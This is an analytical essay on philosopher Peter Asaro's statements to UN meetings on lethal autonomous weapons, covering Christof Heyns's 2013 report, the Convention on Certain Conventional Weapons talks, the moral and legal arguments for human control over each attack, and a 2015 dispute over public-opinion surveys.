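# Peter Asaro's statements to the UN weapons convention meetings on lethal autonomous weapons

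## Christof Heyns's 2013 report and how the subject reached the weapons convention

Peter Asaro is a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York and vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Since 2013 he has argued around United Nations meetings in Geneva and New York that no machine should decide to kill a person. ICRAC (2015) describes itself as an association of scientists, technologists, lawyers and policy experts. It dates from 2009 and co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that began work in April 2013. Asaro gave some of his UN talks as an invited expert speaking for himself. He read out others on ICRAC's behalf, and those express the organisation's position as well as his own.

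Once activated, the weapons at issue select and attack targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, and most other people call them autonomous weapons or killer robots.

### The convention and the law behind it

Most of the diplomacy has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. The convention itself contains only technical provisions, such as those on amendment and entry into force. Restrictions on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and member states can add new ones. In 2013 the CCW had 117 members, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel, South Korea and the United Kingdom, all advanced in this technology. Members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a treaty by objecting. Russia did so in November 2026, when it refused to accept the word "negotiate",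 according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

Campaigners still had a reason to like this forum, because in October 1995 its members had adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, called it the first prohibition since 1868 of a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. She worked on it as a lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, which is a different body from ICRAC. Her account of the negotiations is less encouraging. Sweden and Switzerland first raised the matter in 1986, but the United States still opposed any protocol in January 1995. It changed its policy only three weeks before the conference opened, after a critical report from Human Rights Watch and letters from members of Congress. A few of the most interested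 states then settled the hardest article among themselves and presented their wording as the only one possible. The protocol covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and exempts blinding as a side effect of other military lasers. So consensus can produce a ban before a weapon is used, but probably only one that the military powers will accept.

The arguments that follow use several terms from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction forbids forces to attack civilians or to strike without telling them apart from combatants. Proportionality requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage before they attack. The duty of precaution, in Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians. Article 36 of the same protocol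 requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they adopt it, though each state runs its own review and need not publish the outcome. The Martens Clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human rights law, which is stricter, governs killing outside armed conflict.

### What Heyns reported

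The subject entered UN debate through human rights rather than arms control. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) brought it before the Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, a South African jurist, was the Special Rapporteur, and he used the term "lethal autonomous robotics". He defined it as given above and noted that both the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch accepted this definition.

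Heyns also distinguished weapons by the role a human plays in their use. With a remotely piloted drone, a person is "in the loop" and decides whether to fire, while an autonomous weapon leaves the person out of the loop. A supervisor "on the loop" can override the machine, but Heyns doubted that this means much in practice, because a robot's decision may take nanoseconds and rely on information the supervisor cannot access. He considered such a weapon autonomous in effect. He believed that no army had yet deployed a fully autonomous weapon. The closest existing systems included the American Phalanx naval gun, which detects and engages incoming missiles by itself, and the Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radar emitters.

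Heyns conceded much to supporters of autonomous weapons. He wrote that robots would not kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they do not rape. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a combatant may shoot at once, whereas a machine could move closer and fire only when fired upon. It could also record everything it did. He also reported the argument that states might have a duty to use such weapons if they obeyed the law better than soldiers do. He thought a weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that has to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not.

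Heyns warned that a government that risks none of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and that total deaths could then rise even if each war killed fewer people. He also thought a robot would have difficulty recognising that someone is wounded or trying to surrender. A third concern was that it may be unclear who is responsible for an unlawful killing. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes when they knew or should have known of them, but a commander may not understand the weapon's programming well enough for that test to work. Heyns held that if nobody can bear responsibility for a weapon's effects, its use is unlawful for that reason alone. He did list possible remedies, including assigning responsibility in advance and reviewing the recordings of every lethal use.

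Good enough engineering and legal work could answer all of these objections, but Heyns raised another that it could not, which he therefore called "an overriding consideration". Even if the weapons complied with the law and saved lives on average, it might still be inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, including enemy soldiers. He leaned towards accepting this view, on the grounds that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not hold power over human life. Yet his conclusions place the burden of proof on anyone arguing that specific uses should go ahead, which makes sense only if some uses could be justified. The two positions are hard to reconcile. He seems to have been unwilling to settle the question of principle on his own authority, and he recommended a pause.

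Heyns names Asaro in the text and sets out his argument that humanitarian law already implicitly requires a human to make any decision to use lethal force. If so, every killing that a machine decides on is arbitrary, and arbitrary killing is unlawful in peace and in war. Heyns reports this argument without adopting it. It comes from an article Asaro published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, in a volume dated 2012. Heyns's notes cite that article four times and an earlier paper by Asaro, on whether a robot war could be just, three times.

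### A pause or a ban

Heyns asked the Council to call on every state to declare a national moratorium. States would at least stop testing, producing, assembling, acquiring, transferring, deploying and using these weapons until they had agreed on an international framework. The list omits research and development. This seems deliberate, because elsewhere in the report he counts them among the activities that weapons treaties typically restrict, and he calls the free pursuit of science "a powerful disincentive" to regulating them. He also wanted a panel of experts to propose a framework within a year.

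On 28 May 2013, two days before the Council debated the report, Asaro, who represented ICRAC in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch presented the campaign's views at a press conference and a side event in Geneva. The campaign's *Consensus* (2013) reports that representatives of 25 states attended the side event. Both men stressed the need for human control over each individual strike, according to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* by Article 36, a British member of the campaign (not the treaty provision of the same name). In the campaign's press release that day, *UN* (2013), Asaro demanded that states "take action now" to stop the creation of weapons that would choose targets and fire without meaningful human supervision or control. He cited Heyns's warning that the matter, if left too long, would "quite literally, be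 taken out of human hands".

Stopping the creation of such weapons goes further than Heyns's list, but the larger difference is in how the halt would end. Heyns left open whether the eventual framework would prohibit the weapons, regulate them or permit some of them. The campaign already wanted a permanent treaty ban, with matching national laws, and called his moratorium a first step towards that ban.

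Heyns's reasoning helps explain why the campaign was willing to start with a moratorium. Before a technology exists, people know too little about its risks to design good rules, but once it exists, the industries and armies that have it may block any rules. A moratorium prevents that obstruction while states work out what the rules should be. It also requires less of a government, which can declare one without waiting for a consensus in Geneva or first agreeing that the weapons are wrong in principle. The risk for the campaign was that the pause would end in regulation instead of a ban.

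The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots summarized Heyns's report in *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), where it credited him with finding that new international law was "urgently needed". This was a rather generous reading, because he wrote that if the legal framework has to be reinforced, states must do it while they still can. Heyns and the campaign also differed over a Pentagon directive of November 2012 that restricts autonomous weapons unless officials follow certain procedures. Heyns commended it as a form of moratorium, while the campaign objected that it might lapse after five years and that senior officials could waive it.

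### Accountability and moral judgement

Heyns took the problem of responsibility further at an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held in Geneva in March 2014, attended by 21 states and 13 independent experts. Asaro also spoke there, in his own name. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) includes both men's summaries.

Heyns assumed for the sake of argument that the weapons are sometimes lawful, and asked what happens when one of them shoots a person who has surrendered. Courts normally hold people to account for decisions they controlled, but here no person took the decision, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Courts could look instead to the "wider loop" of people who built, bought and switched on the weapon, but Heyns expected this to fail often. A criminal conviction requires a guilty mind, and an operator who used an authorised weapon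 within its limits can hardly be expected to have foreseen unpredictable behaviour. Each programmer writes only part of the software. States can pay compensation, but they do not bear criminal guilt. If responsibility is spread across all of these, it may have no practical effect.

His main conclusion from this was that "Accountability follows control" and that every state has a duty to ensure meaningful human control over each attack. He admitted that people would keep disputing what "meaningful human control" means. He proposed handling the grey area with stricter Article 36 reviews, limits on where and for how long a weapon may operate, and licences for operators.

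Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth offered a partial answer at the same meeting. He argued that if an autonomous system replaced a drone crew, the crew's moral responsibility would be added to what the commanders and ministers above them already bear. That is plausible as a claim about morality, but it helps less with Heyns's problem, which is whether a court could convict any of those people.

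Asaro focused on the decision to kill, whereas Heyns had focused on accountability afterwards. Asaro argued that the law may permit a killing that is still wrong, and that only a moral agent can judge whether a particular killing is justified. If a state made commanders criminally liable for everything their autonomous weapons did, Heyns's accountability argument would be much weaker, though he might reply that judges would sympathise with the accused. Asaro's argument would still apply, because nobody would have judged that the particular person killed should die. But Asaro has to defend a strong claim about what no algorithm can do, while Heyns needs only the weaker claim that the people who deploy these weapons cannot fully predict what they will do. Both asked for the same remedy, and Heyns kept his objection of principle alongside the legal one, now describing it in terms of human dignity.

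Asaro was still drawing on Heyns on 13 May 2025, when he delivered ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*. He ended it with Heyns's line "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", which he used to close an argument about who may judge a killing. Heyns had said it in arguing for the moratorium when he presented his report to the Council. He went on to say that taking any life deserves some deliberation, and that a decision to let machines kill deserves a "collective pause worldwide", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

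### From the Council to the convention

The Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. Twenty states spoke by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' count and 24 by Article 36's, and none opposed further discussion. Pakistan wanted a ban modelled on the blinding-laser protocol. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported a moratorium. Only the United Kingdom rejected both a ban and a moratorium, arguing that existing law was sufficient. The European Union also thought existing law adequate. After the first CCW meeting a year later, Matthew Waxman, a Columbia law professor who had served in the George W. Bush administration, told the Arms Control Association that many states saw existing law as a robust framework for new weapons.

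Brazil and France suggested taking the subject to the CCW, and states acted there. By May 2014, none had proposed any specific step in the Human Rights Council, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *First UN meeting on killer robots*. The move brought the question to a body built for weapons treaties, but it also gave each of the military powers a veto, whereas the Council can pass resolutions by majority vote.

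On 11 November 2013 the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed a three-day informal meeting on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Gandenberger (2013), in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*, reported that Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then suggested adding "existing" technologies, without success. In written recommendations of 14 November, ICRAC also warned that the word "emerging" might discourage states from examining weapons already in service. It asked for a formal group of governmental experts, a five-day meeting and a mandate that also covered non-lethal weapons.

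States adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November. They extended the May 2014 meeting to four days and kept it informal and limited to lethal systems. The experts were to discuss the questions set by the mandate but could not negotiate. Asaro, speaking as ICRAC's vice-chairman, called the week's work "a hopeful first step towards an international ban on autonomous weapons systems".

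## The moral argument he made in 2014 and restated in 2025

Asaro presented his moral case in Geneva twice in the spring of 2014, first at the ICRC's expert meeting in March and then on 14 May at the first CCW meeting, where he shared the ethics session with Dominique Lambert of the University of Namur in Belgium. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* gives the title of his May talk as "Ethical questions raised by military applications of robotics". It lists him under ICRAC, but he spoke as an invited expert, and ICRAC made its own statements.

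Two campaigners described the May talk. Wareham (2014), in *Report on Activities*, writes that Asaro said a machine cannot consider the value of human life and asked for a norm of meaningful human control over every use of violent force. Acheson (2014), in *Law and morality*, quotes him as saying "Morality is a process", which includes choosing a perspective and deciding what kind of world one wants to live in. Both accounts fit his written summary of the March talk, where he gave the reasoning in full.

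### From what is lawful to what is right

Most of the legal debate was about whether a machine could satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality. Asaro objected that this makes the weapons' acceptability depend on engineering alone. The law lets a soldier kill any enemy combatant who is not wounded or surrendering, he argued, but that does not mean the soldier should. If the mission can succeed without killing a combatant, it is better to spare them. So a weapon might pass an Article 36 review and still be objectionable once armies use it widely.

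He argued next that if states write new law, they should base it on morality. He cited the Martens Clause as a valid source, and the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as proof that people with different moral theories can agree. At the May meeting Nils Melzer, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said the clause was not a binding rule. The United States said it merely restates customary law, and objected that if it did more, the law would change every time public opinion did. The ICRC answered that the International Court of Justice regards the clause as customary law and as an effective response to fast-changing technology. But Asaro had cited the clause as a basis for new law, so a government could deny that the clause already prohibits anything and still consider it a good reason to sign a treaty.

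In his third step, Asaro inferred from Article 57, which sets out the duty of precaution, that commanders must reason morally about the harm to civilians and weigh it against military necessity "for each and every attack". *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro 2012), the article that Heyns had drawn on, gives the example of the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking part in the fighting. A civilian loses protection only if the act is likely to do enough harm, causes it directly, and is designed to help one side against the other. Whoever applies these tests has to understand intentions and local circumstances, including whether the civilian is only defending himself. Asaro concluded that the law imposes a duty to deliberate and does not prescribe a calculation.

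Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, disagreed at the March meeting. He thought the targeting rules call for an objective assessment of facts, and he would have welcomed an agreed formula for proportionality. He accepted that the law binds only human beings, but he thought the people who plan an attack may be far from it in time and place, as long as they set the parameters, make sure the robot keeps to them and give it the information it needs.

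The two men therefore disagreed mainly about timing. Asaro wanted a person to deliberate about each attack, whereas Sassòli thought a person could deliberate beforehand about a class of attacks. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which does not settle the matter. Sassòli's reading adds less to the text, since Asaro admitted that its drafters never imagined a machine making the decision. But Sassòli conceded that the military advantage of hitting a target changes constantly with the commander's plans, so a machine would need regular updates. He called this "the most serious IHL [international humanitarian law] argument" against weapons that stay autonomous for long periods. The need for updates limits how far ahead people can deliberate, but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

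Matthew Waxman went further in May, challenging the idea that complying with the law inherently requires human judgement and calling a ban unnecessary and inappropriate.

### Whether killing by machine is arbitrary

In the fourth step of his argument, Asaro claimed that algorithms cannot reason morally. He described moral reasoning as seeing a situation from conflicting perspectives, weighing values that have no common measure, and choosing an action one can take responsibility for. He wrote that people often do this badly but that it is "impossible for algorithms". Shortly before that, he had made the weaker claim that programs would not do it "at least for the foreseeable future". He gave much less support for the claim that it is impossible. His main evidence was that no programmer can anticipate every situation, which is a good objection to rules written by hand but a weaker one to systems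 that learn from data. Israel told the May meeting that it was "unfounded" to say machines could "never" reach certain capabilities, and that seems right as a point about performance.

The last step of Asaro's argument does not depend on how well the weapon performs. He argued that taking a life is justified only if another rational or moral agent determines that it is. A machine can check whether someone meets its definition of a lawful target but cannot judge whether that is a good enough reason to kill the person, so any killing without meaningful human control is "by definition, arbitrary".

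Asaro's argument partly assumes what it should prove. People normally call a killing arbitrary when it has no good reason or follows no rule. In that sense, a machine that fires only on people who meet carefully drafted criteria does not kill arbitrarily, though a panicking soldier may well do so. Asaro uses the word for a killing that nobody has judged to be justified. His conclusion follows from that definition, but he still has to show that such killings are wrong.

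The 2012 article's reason is that due process includes the right to question a rule and how officials apply it, and to appeal to human understanding. This is persuasive for courts and the police, but less so for a battlefield, where people get no hearing before they are shelled. Asaro acknowledged in March that gunners do not consciously target each person they hit. He replied that a human still makes the targeting decision and understands what the weapon is likely to do. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may understand that too. Asaro could say that soldiers accept the risk of being killed only by opponents who can weigh their actions. He did not make that argument in March, and a conscript might deny having accepted any risk.

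The United States similarly said in the ethics session that weapons are tools, and that the people who decide when and where to deploy them are responsible for doing so ethically and legally. David Akerson, another ICRAC member, answered that the machine selects and kills after deployment, when no human is in the loop (Acheson, 2014, *Meaningful deliberation*). His reply is strong if the weapon roams a city for days, but much weaker if a commander launches it at a column of tanks they have just seen on an empty road. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the commander knows at launch, and limits on how long and where the weapon operates can increase that knowledge.

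Asaro also wrote that an arbitrary killing of this kind "might be lawful under existing IHL" and still be immoral, although in the argument that Heyns reported, such a killing was unlawful as well. Allowing that it might be lawful probably helps Asaro, because his moral argument can then stand even if Sassòli is right about Article 57.

Improvements in machines would weaken the claim that they cannot judge well, but not the claim that only a moral agent may decide, which concerns authority rather than accuracy. Asaro separated the two questions in 2012, in reply to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software that would block any action the law prohibits. He wrote that no level of performance would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human in matters of justice, and that the officials who rule on a person's rights must be human. The March version is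 less strict because it requires a "rational or moral agent", so a machine that became one could decide. The 2012 version would still exclude that machine, but Asaro would then have to explain why being human matters apart from the ability to reason morally.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues against Asaro that using autonomous weapons would often be morally appropriate. He sees similarities between automata and the structure of law and morality, and he thinks machines without human biases should administer and enforce the law as far as possible. A partial answer in Asaro's article is that law is always incomplete, so someone has to interpret it and sometimes decide that a rule does not fit the case.

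### Four moral theories and human dignity

Asaro argued that four moral theories all support a prohibition, so that his conclusion would not depend on any one of them. He said that none of the four was correct by itself. His rights-based argument is the one about arbitrary killing.

Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, is the most difficult moral theory for his argument. Arkin told the CCW meeting on 13 May that human beings are "the weakest point in the kill chain" and that properly developed robots could save civilian lives. In the ethics session the next day, the United States asked how fewer civilian casualties would affect the moral calculation. Asaro had already answered in March that proponents must show how probable this outcome is as well as how good it would be. He said that only a handful of countries formally review new weapons, and that nothing ensures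 that the weapons that spread around the world will be the carefully developed ones. He also listed hacking, unintended attacks and political instability among the risks. Because of this uncertainty, he placed the burden of proof on proponents, who would have to establish processes that "guarantee" a good result.

Asaro was right to ask about probability, but the burden of proof does not follow from utilitarianism. A utilitarian would compare the best estimates for both policies and count the civilians whom human soldiers kill under a ban. No weapons policy can guarantee its results.

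Another argument for autonomous weapons was that they would commit fewer atrocities. Sassòli, like Heyns, pointed out that robots do not rape. According to Acheson's account, Heather Roff of ICRAC replied that rape in war has often been an instrument of state policy. Robots that obey every order would not prevent crimes that a government orders.

In Opinio Juris' *Autonomous Weapons at Chatham House* (2014), written after a London conference that February, a legal scholar sceptical of a ban described the disagreement over whether autonomous weapons should be banned even if they would save lives. He found it troubling to accept the additional civilian deaths that a ban would then cause, while its supporters held that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity. Asaro wrote that even proof of better protection would leave the other moral objections standing. He is therefore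 committed to a ban that might lead to more deaths, although he thought this outcome unlikely. In 2014 he and Arkin were closer on what to do next. Arkin thought a ban premature, but he supported a moratorium and opposed deployment unless the weapons could comply with humanitarian law.

Some critics dismissed the moral objection as an "ugh factor". Asaro answered with sentimentalism, the theory that moral feelings guide our decisions before we can put them into rules. He said the legal ban on "superfluous injury" began as a widespread feeling that certain wounds were cruel and militarily pointless. Lawyers later turned that feeling into a concept, and he hoped they would do the same with meaningful human control. Canada replied in May that the "ugh factor" may vary between societies and could disappear as civilian robots become common. Germany agreed that what people accept changes with technology,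 but it did not want society to get used to machines deciding over life and death. Canada's prediction is plausible. People can get used to things that are wrong, so a fading reaction would not prove that it was mistaken, but it would deprive Asaro of this argument, which he admitted depends on what most people feel.

Asaro argued from virtue that operators who no longer decide whether to shoot lose the chance to exercise moral character. Peter Lee's reply, that responsibility would pass up the chain of command, also applies to this argument. Lee compared the British bombing of Germany in the Second World War, present-day drone operations and a future autonomous system, and listed who would be responsible in each, from the prime minister down. He agreed with Asaro that a machine will never be capable of ethical judgement, and disagreed only about whether responsibility disappears. But a minister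 who approves a campaign does not judge the person on a drone crew's screen, and Asaro thought that somebody must. The argument from virtue is the least persuasive of the four, because if the machines did protect civilians better, the moral development of soldiers would be a poor reason to refuse them.

Asaro's last argument was about human dignity. He pointed out that the law already takes into account how and why people die, since the attacker's intention can determine whether a death is a tragic accident or a war crime. He then compared killing by machine with slavery and torture, which are wrong partly because they lower the value of human life for everyone. The comparison is suggestive, but slavery and torture degrade their victims whoever inflicts them. It is harder to see why a soldier who dies instantly is degraded more by a machine's bullet than by a person's. Asaro seems to have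 recognised this, because he wrote only that "we may decide" that such killing diminishes human dignity.

These ideas reached the diplomats. The ICRC's statement to the May meeting, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), presented highlights of the March discussions, and the ICRC's published summary included the dignity argument. Thomas Nash, who directed the group Article 36, cited Asaro's talk of the day before in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*. He concluded that the principles of humanity require human moral reasoning over individual attacks and that a new treaty should state this. By the last day, according to Acheson's *Ethics, law, and the principles of humanity*, meaningful human control was the main point of agreement, though India found the term vague and the United States thought it too narrow. Pakistan worried that it might become a substitute for a ban.

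### The 2025 statement

In May 2025, Asaro delivered an ethics statement in New York that expressed ICRAC's views as well as his own. ICRAC noted that ethics had not been the main subject of the CCW's expert talks for many years. Much of the statement repeats his 2014 argument, including the claim that any life an algorithm decides to take is "by definition, taken arbitrarily". The new material concerns which targets a machine may attack.

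ICRAC adopted the outlines of the ICRC's two-tier proposal, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and regulate the rest. Regulated weapons could select and attack objects that are military by nature, such as military vehicles and installations, if humans can safely supervise the weapons. They could not attack civilian objects, even when enemy forces are using those objects and a human could lawfully attack them.

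Civilian objects are excluded because attacking them requires a judgement of proportionality, which ICRAC considers fundamentally moral. Someone has to weigh what a target contributes to a military strategy against what infrastructure means to a family or a country, and above all against human lives. These values are not numbers, and any figure a programmer assigns to them is "arbitrary at best". Training a system on data doesn't help, because then no human takes responsibility for the values it contains. The point about training updates the 2014 argument, which concerned programs that people write.

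Sassòli might answer that commanders also have to make a yes-or-no decision, and that people would choose the numbers in his formula. That is true, but people would choose the numbers before knowing the case. ICRAC's objection applies even if the formula gives good answers on average. A more serious difficulty is that proportionality also applies to attacks on tanks. If a tank stops beside an apartment building, someone has to weigh the residents' lives against the value of destroying the tank. Sorting targets by type does not remove that judgement, so supervision would have to include it.

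ICRAC granted that soldiers on foot might legally count as military objects by nature, and that they can be as dangerous as a tank, but it sees a moral difference in the purpose of the attack. It argues that war is justified, if at all, by the need to reduce the enemy's ability to use force, and that killing is only a means to that end. The purpose of attacking a tank is to remove the threat, while accepting that the people inside may die, whereas the purpose of a weapon that targets people is to destroy them.

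This distinction cannot support the prohibition by itself. An ordinary rifleman also aims at people, and ICRAC does not say that this should be prohibited. A machine that fires only on armed soldiers could also be meant to remove a threat. The rifleman differs from the machine in that he can judge whether to shoot, which is the same argument Asaro made in 2014.

ICRAC's argument is clearer with its term "pre-authorize" than with "arbitrary". Engineers building a machine that hunts people must first create a digital profile of those it should attack. Whoever approves the profile in effect authorizes the killing of everyone who matches it, before knowing who they are or what they will be doing. Sassòli proposed that humans set the parameters in advance, which ICRAC rejects when the targets are people. ICRAC also feared that allowing armies to target soldiers this way would make the practice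 more acceptable elsewhere.

### How far his view changed

Some of the change since 2014 is in how autonomous weapons are defined. In March 2014 Asaro defined them as systems that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, so a ban on them would not cover a closely supervised weapon that attacks empty radar stations. By 2025 ICRAC was using the term for any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, whether or not it is under adequate control. ICRAC therefore had to say which autonomous weapons it would allow, and some of those might not have counted as autonomous under Asaro's earlier definition.

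In 2012 Asaro counted any system as autonomous if it could initiate lethal force without a human's specific and deliberate decision. He wanted a treaty requiring an informed human decision about the lives at stake "in each and every use of force", and in 2014 he still wanted human control over every use. A person who supervises a weapon while it picks out tanks may not decide on each attack. Unless supervision includes that decision, ICRAC now accepts something that Asaro used to reject, and the definition does not explain this change.

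The case of the tank crew shows how much Asaro has conceded. The crew die because a machine selected their vehicle, and under ICRAC's sentence about lives lost to algorithms, their deaths are arbitrary. ICRAC could reply that the supervisor made the decision, but the supervisor would then have to approve each attack. If ICRAC replied instead that the machine targeted only the vehicle, it would be accepting that a machine may sometimes cause deaths that no moral agent has judged to be justified.

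## The 2015 dispute over what public opinion shows

Only one of Asaro's 2014 arguments, the argument from moral feelings, depends on how many people agree with him. But campaigners also wanted to show that the public opposed the weapons, because the Martens Clause mentions the public conscience. Human Rights Watch cited the clause in a 2012 report calling for a ban. In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a survey to find out whether people were as opposed as the organisation claimed. She recalled in Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) that a majority of Americans were, including a majority of military personnel. On 17 April 2015, the last day of the second CCW expert meeting, Human Rights Watch (2015) told governments that there was "already strong evidence" that the weapons offend the public conscience.

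The political scientist Michael Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, had questioned that kind of evidence the day before. His invited talk, *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), included a survey in which people's opposition depended on what he told them about the weapons. Asaro answered him in the same session. He spoke in the first person, but ICRAC (2015) published the answer as its own statement, so it expresses the organisation's position as well as his.

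Before discussing the survey, Asaro replied to a question from China, apparently the one about swarms, which the Chinese delegate had compared to insects attacking a country or a city. Asaro said that security experts already worried about mass attacks with conventional weapons on strategically important sites. He said autonomous weapons would create new ways to carry out such attacks and would raise the risk of pre-emptive strikes, "up to and including nuclear weapons". He did not explain the connection. Presumably a government that expects a swarm to destroy its missiles or command posts has a reason to fire first, whether or not the public approves of the weapons.

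### The two surveys

Horowitz published his research in early 2016. He surveyed a convenience sample of Americans, who were easy to recruit and not necessarily typical of the population. Jason Millar and AJung Moon reproduce some of his wording in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*. He told respondents that drones have remote pilots, whereas autonomous weapons make targeting and firing decisions without a human in the loop. One group then simply said whether they would approve or disapprove of the United States developing such weapons. According to Carpenter, 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure.

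Other groups answered the same question with extra information. In one of his two experiments, Horowitz varied whether the weapons would be used to protect American personnel on ships and bases or to attack, and whether they would be more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the description made the weapons seem more necessary. He concluded that opposition is "contextual" and that it was too early to argue from public opposition that the weapons violate the public conscience.

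Asaro contrasted this survey with one from the Open Roboethics initiative, a Canadian think tank that Moon co-founded and where Millar also worked. The initiative's *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015) reports that 1,002 people in 54 countries answered its survey online, in 14 languages. When asked to imagine their country at war, 71% did not want it to use autonomous weapons in preference to remotely operated ones. If their country came under attack, 60% would rather face remotely operated weapons than autonomous ones. Of the respondents, 67% said all types of autonomous weapon should be banned, and 56% said nobody should develop or use them.

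Those figures date from November 2015, so Asaro could not have had them in April. On 10 April the initiative was still inviting people to take part and offered the survey in only three languages, according to Robohub's *Should robots make life/death decisions* (2015). Moon spoke at a side event of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on 14 April, and Asaro cited the early results from a presentation that day.

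Anyone could answer the survey, and the initiative asked readers to pass it on. People who dislike the idea of killer robots were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages are a poor guide to world opinion. The question about a ban started from the premise that states were going to ban certain types, then asked which types respondents most wanted to include. This wording may be why more people favoured a complete ban than said that nobody should develop or use the weapons. If so, the survey that Asaro preferred also supports Horowitz's point that answers depend on how researchers ask the question.

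### Asaro's objections

Asaro agreed with Horowitz that public opinion is not the same as public conscience. He said that majorities often want things that are unjust to minorities, and that opinions may shift while the underlying moral principles, such as human rights and human dignity, do not. The Open Roboethics initiative also accepted that no single survey can measure the public conscience. Moon told the CCW this in a speech that November, printed in Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to United Nations CCW* (2015).

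Asaro then disputed Horowitz's explanation for why the surveys differed. Horowitz attributed the difference to the context he had supplied, but Asaro said the Open Roboethics survey supplied more. Asaro was right about that, since the survey defined both kinds of weapon, compared them, distinguished attack from defence and listed arguments on each side. But everyone who took it received the same information, apart from changes in the order of some questions, so the results could not show how the information affected the answers. Horowitz was able to measure that effect because he gave different descriptions to different groups. Asaro may also have had the wrong survey in mind, since Horowitz later wrote that his starting point was Carpenter's.

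Asaro also argued that a poll is evidence of conscience only if it clearly connects opinions to moral values. He thought the Open Roboethics survey did this, because it asked about reasons. He said the main reason for rejecting the weapons among "overwhelming majorities of multiple nations" was that it is wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions. This was the most popular of the listed reasons in the final results, but only 34% chose it. The survey also asked everyone, including people who supported the weapons, for the main reason to reject them, so supporters could pick the objection they found strongest without being persuaded by it. The answers show which argument people considered most important, but not why opponents rejected the weapons.

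Carpenter's 2013 survey met his requirement better. She let people explain their views in their own words. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, though some also feared the robots would go wrong. Most supporters wanted to protect their own forces, and few mentioned protecting civilians.

Asaro's main criticism was that Horowitz had "conflated" the wish to protect troops with opinions about autonomous weapons. Millar and Moon illustrate the problem with an invented question about whether the government should develop "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. Someone who doesn't know what a phased cyclotron is might still say yes because they want protection from terrorists.

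Horowitz's design partly addresses this criticism. He varied the weapons' purpose and effectiveness separately, which let him estimate how much each affected support. But he did not ask a comparable group about remotely operated weapons guarding the same ships, so he could not tell whether people had become more willing to let a machine decide or would have approved of anything that kept sailors safe. The Open Roboethics comparison handles this better because remote operators are also out of danger, and wanting to protect them gives little reason to prefer autonomy. Answers to that question from a representative sample would have been good evidence for Asaro.

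The protective scenario also involved a use of autonomous weapons that is easy to support. A respondent may have pictured something like the Phalanx gun that ships already carry, and could approve of that while objecting to a machine that picks out people to kill.

### Horowitz's reply

Wareham's account of the 2015 meeting mentions comments on Horowitz's survey from Sierra Leone, Russia and ICRAC, but no reply from Horowitz. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, a March 2016 response to Carpenter, he did argue that support conditional on protecting troops was his finding and not a flaw in his method. Governments will describe new weapons by their purpose, and voters who know little about the subject will judge them on that basis.

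Carpenter had objected that Horowitz tested only circumstances that favour the weapons, and none in which they malfunction or kill civilians. Horowitz said this was not quite right, since he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than others, but he admitted that he never described them as worse. He explained that earlier research had already found opposition, and that he wanted to see whether it would persist when people heard good news about the weapons. He expected bad news to increase it.

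He also said he had not tried to measure the public conscience directly, and he cited Asaro's view that public attitudes are only one part of it. His evidence showed only that opposition in polls was too changeable to prove that the public conscience condemns autonomous weapons, not that it accepts them.

Carpenter thought that even this conceded too much to pragmatism. She noted that some Americans change their minds about torture when pollsters describe a ticking bomb and assume that torture works, but that this does not mean they have no moral objection to it. She added that 50% of Horowitz's respondents remained strongly opposed after hearing his favourable descriptions. This is no lower than the 48% who were opposed without them, so the descriptions may have won over undecided people more than opponents.

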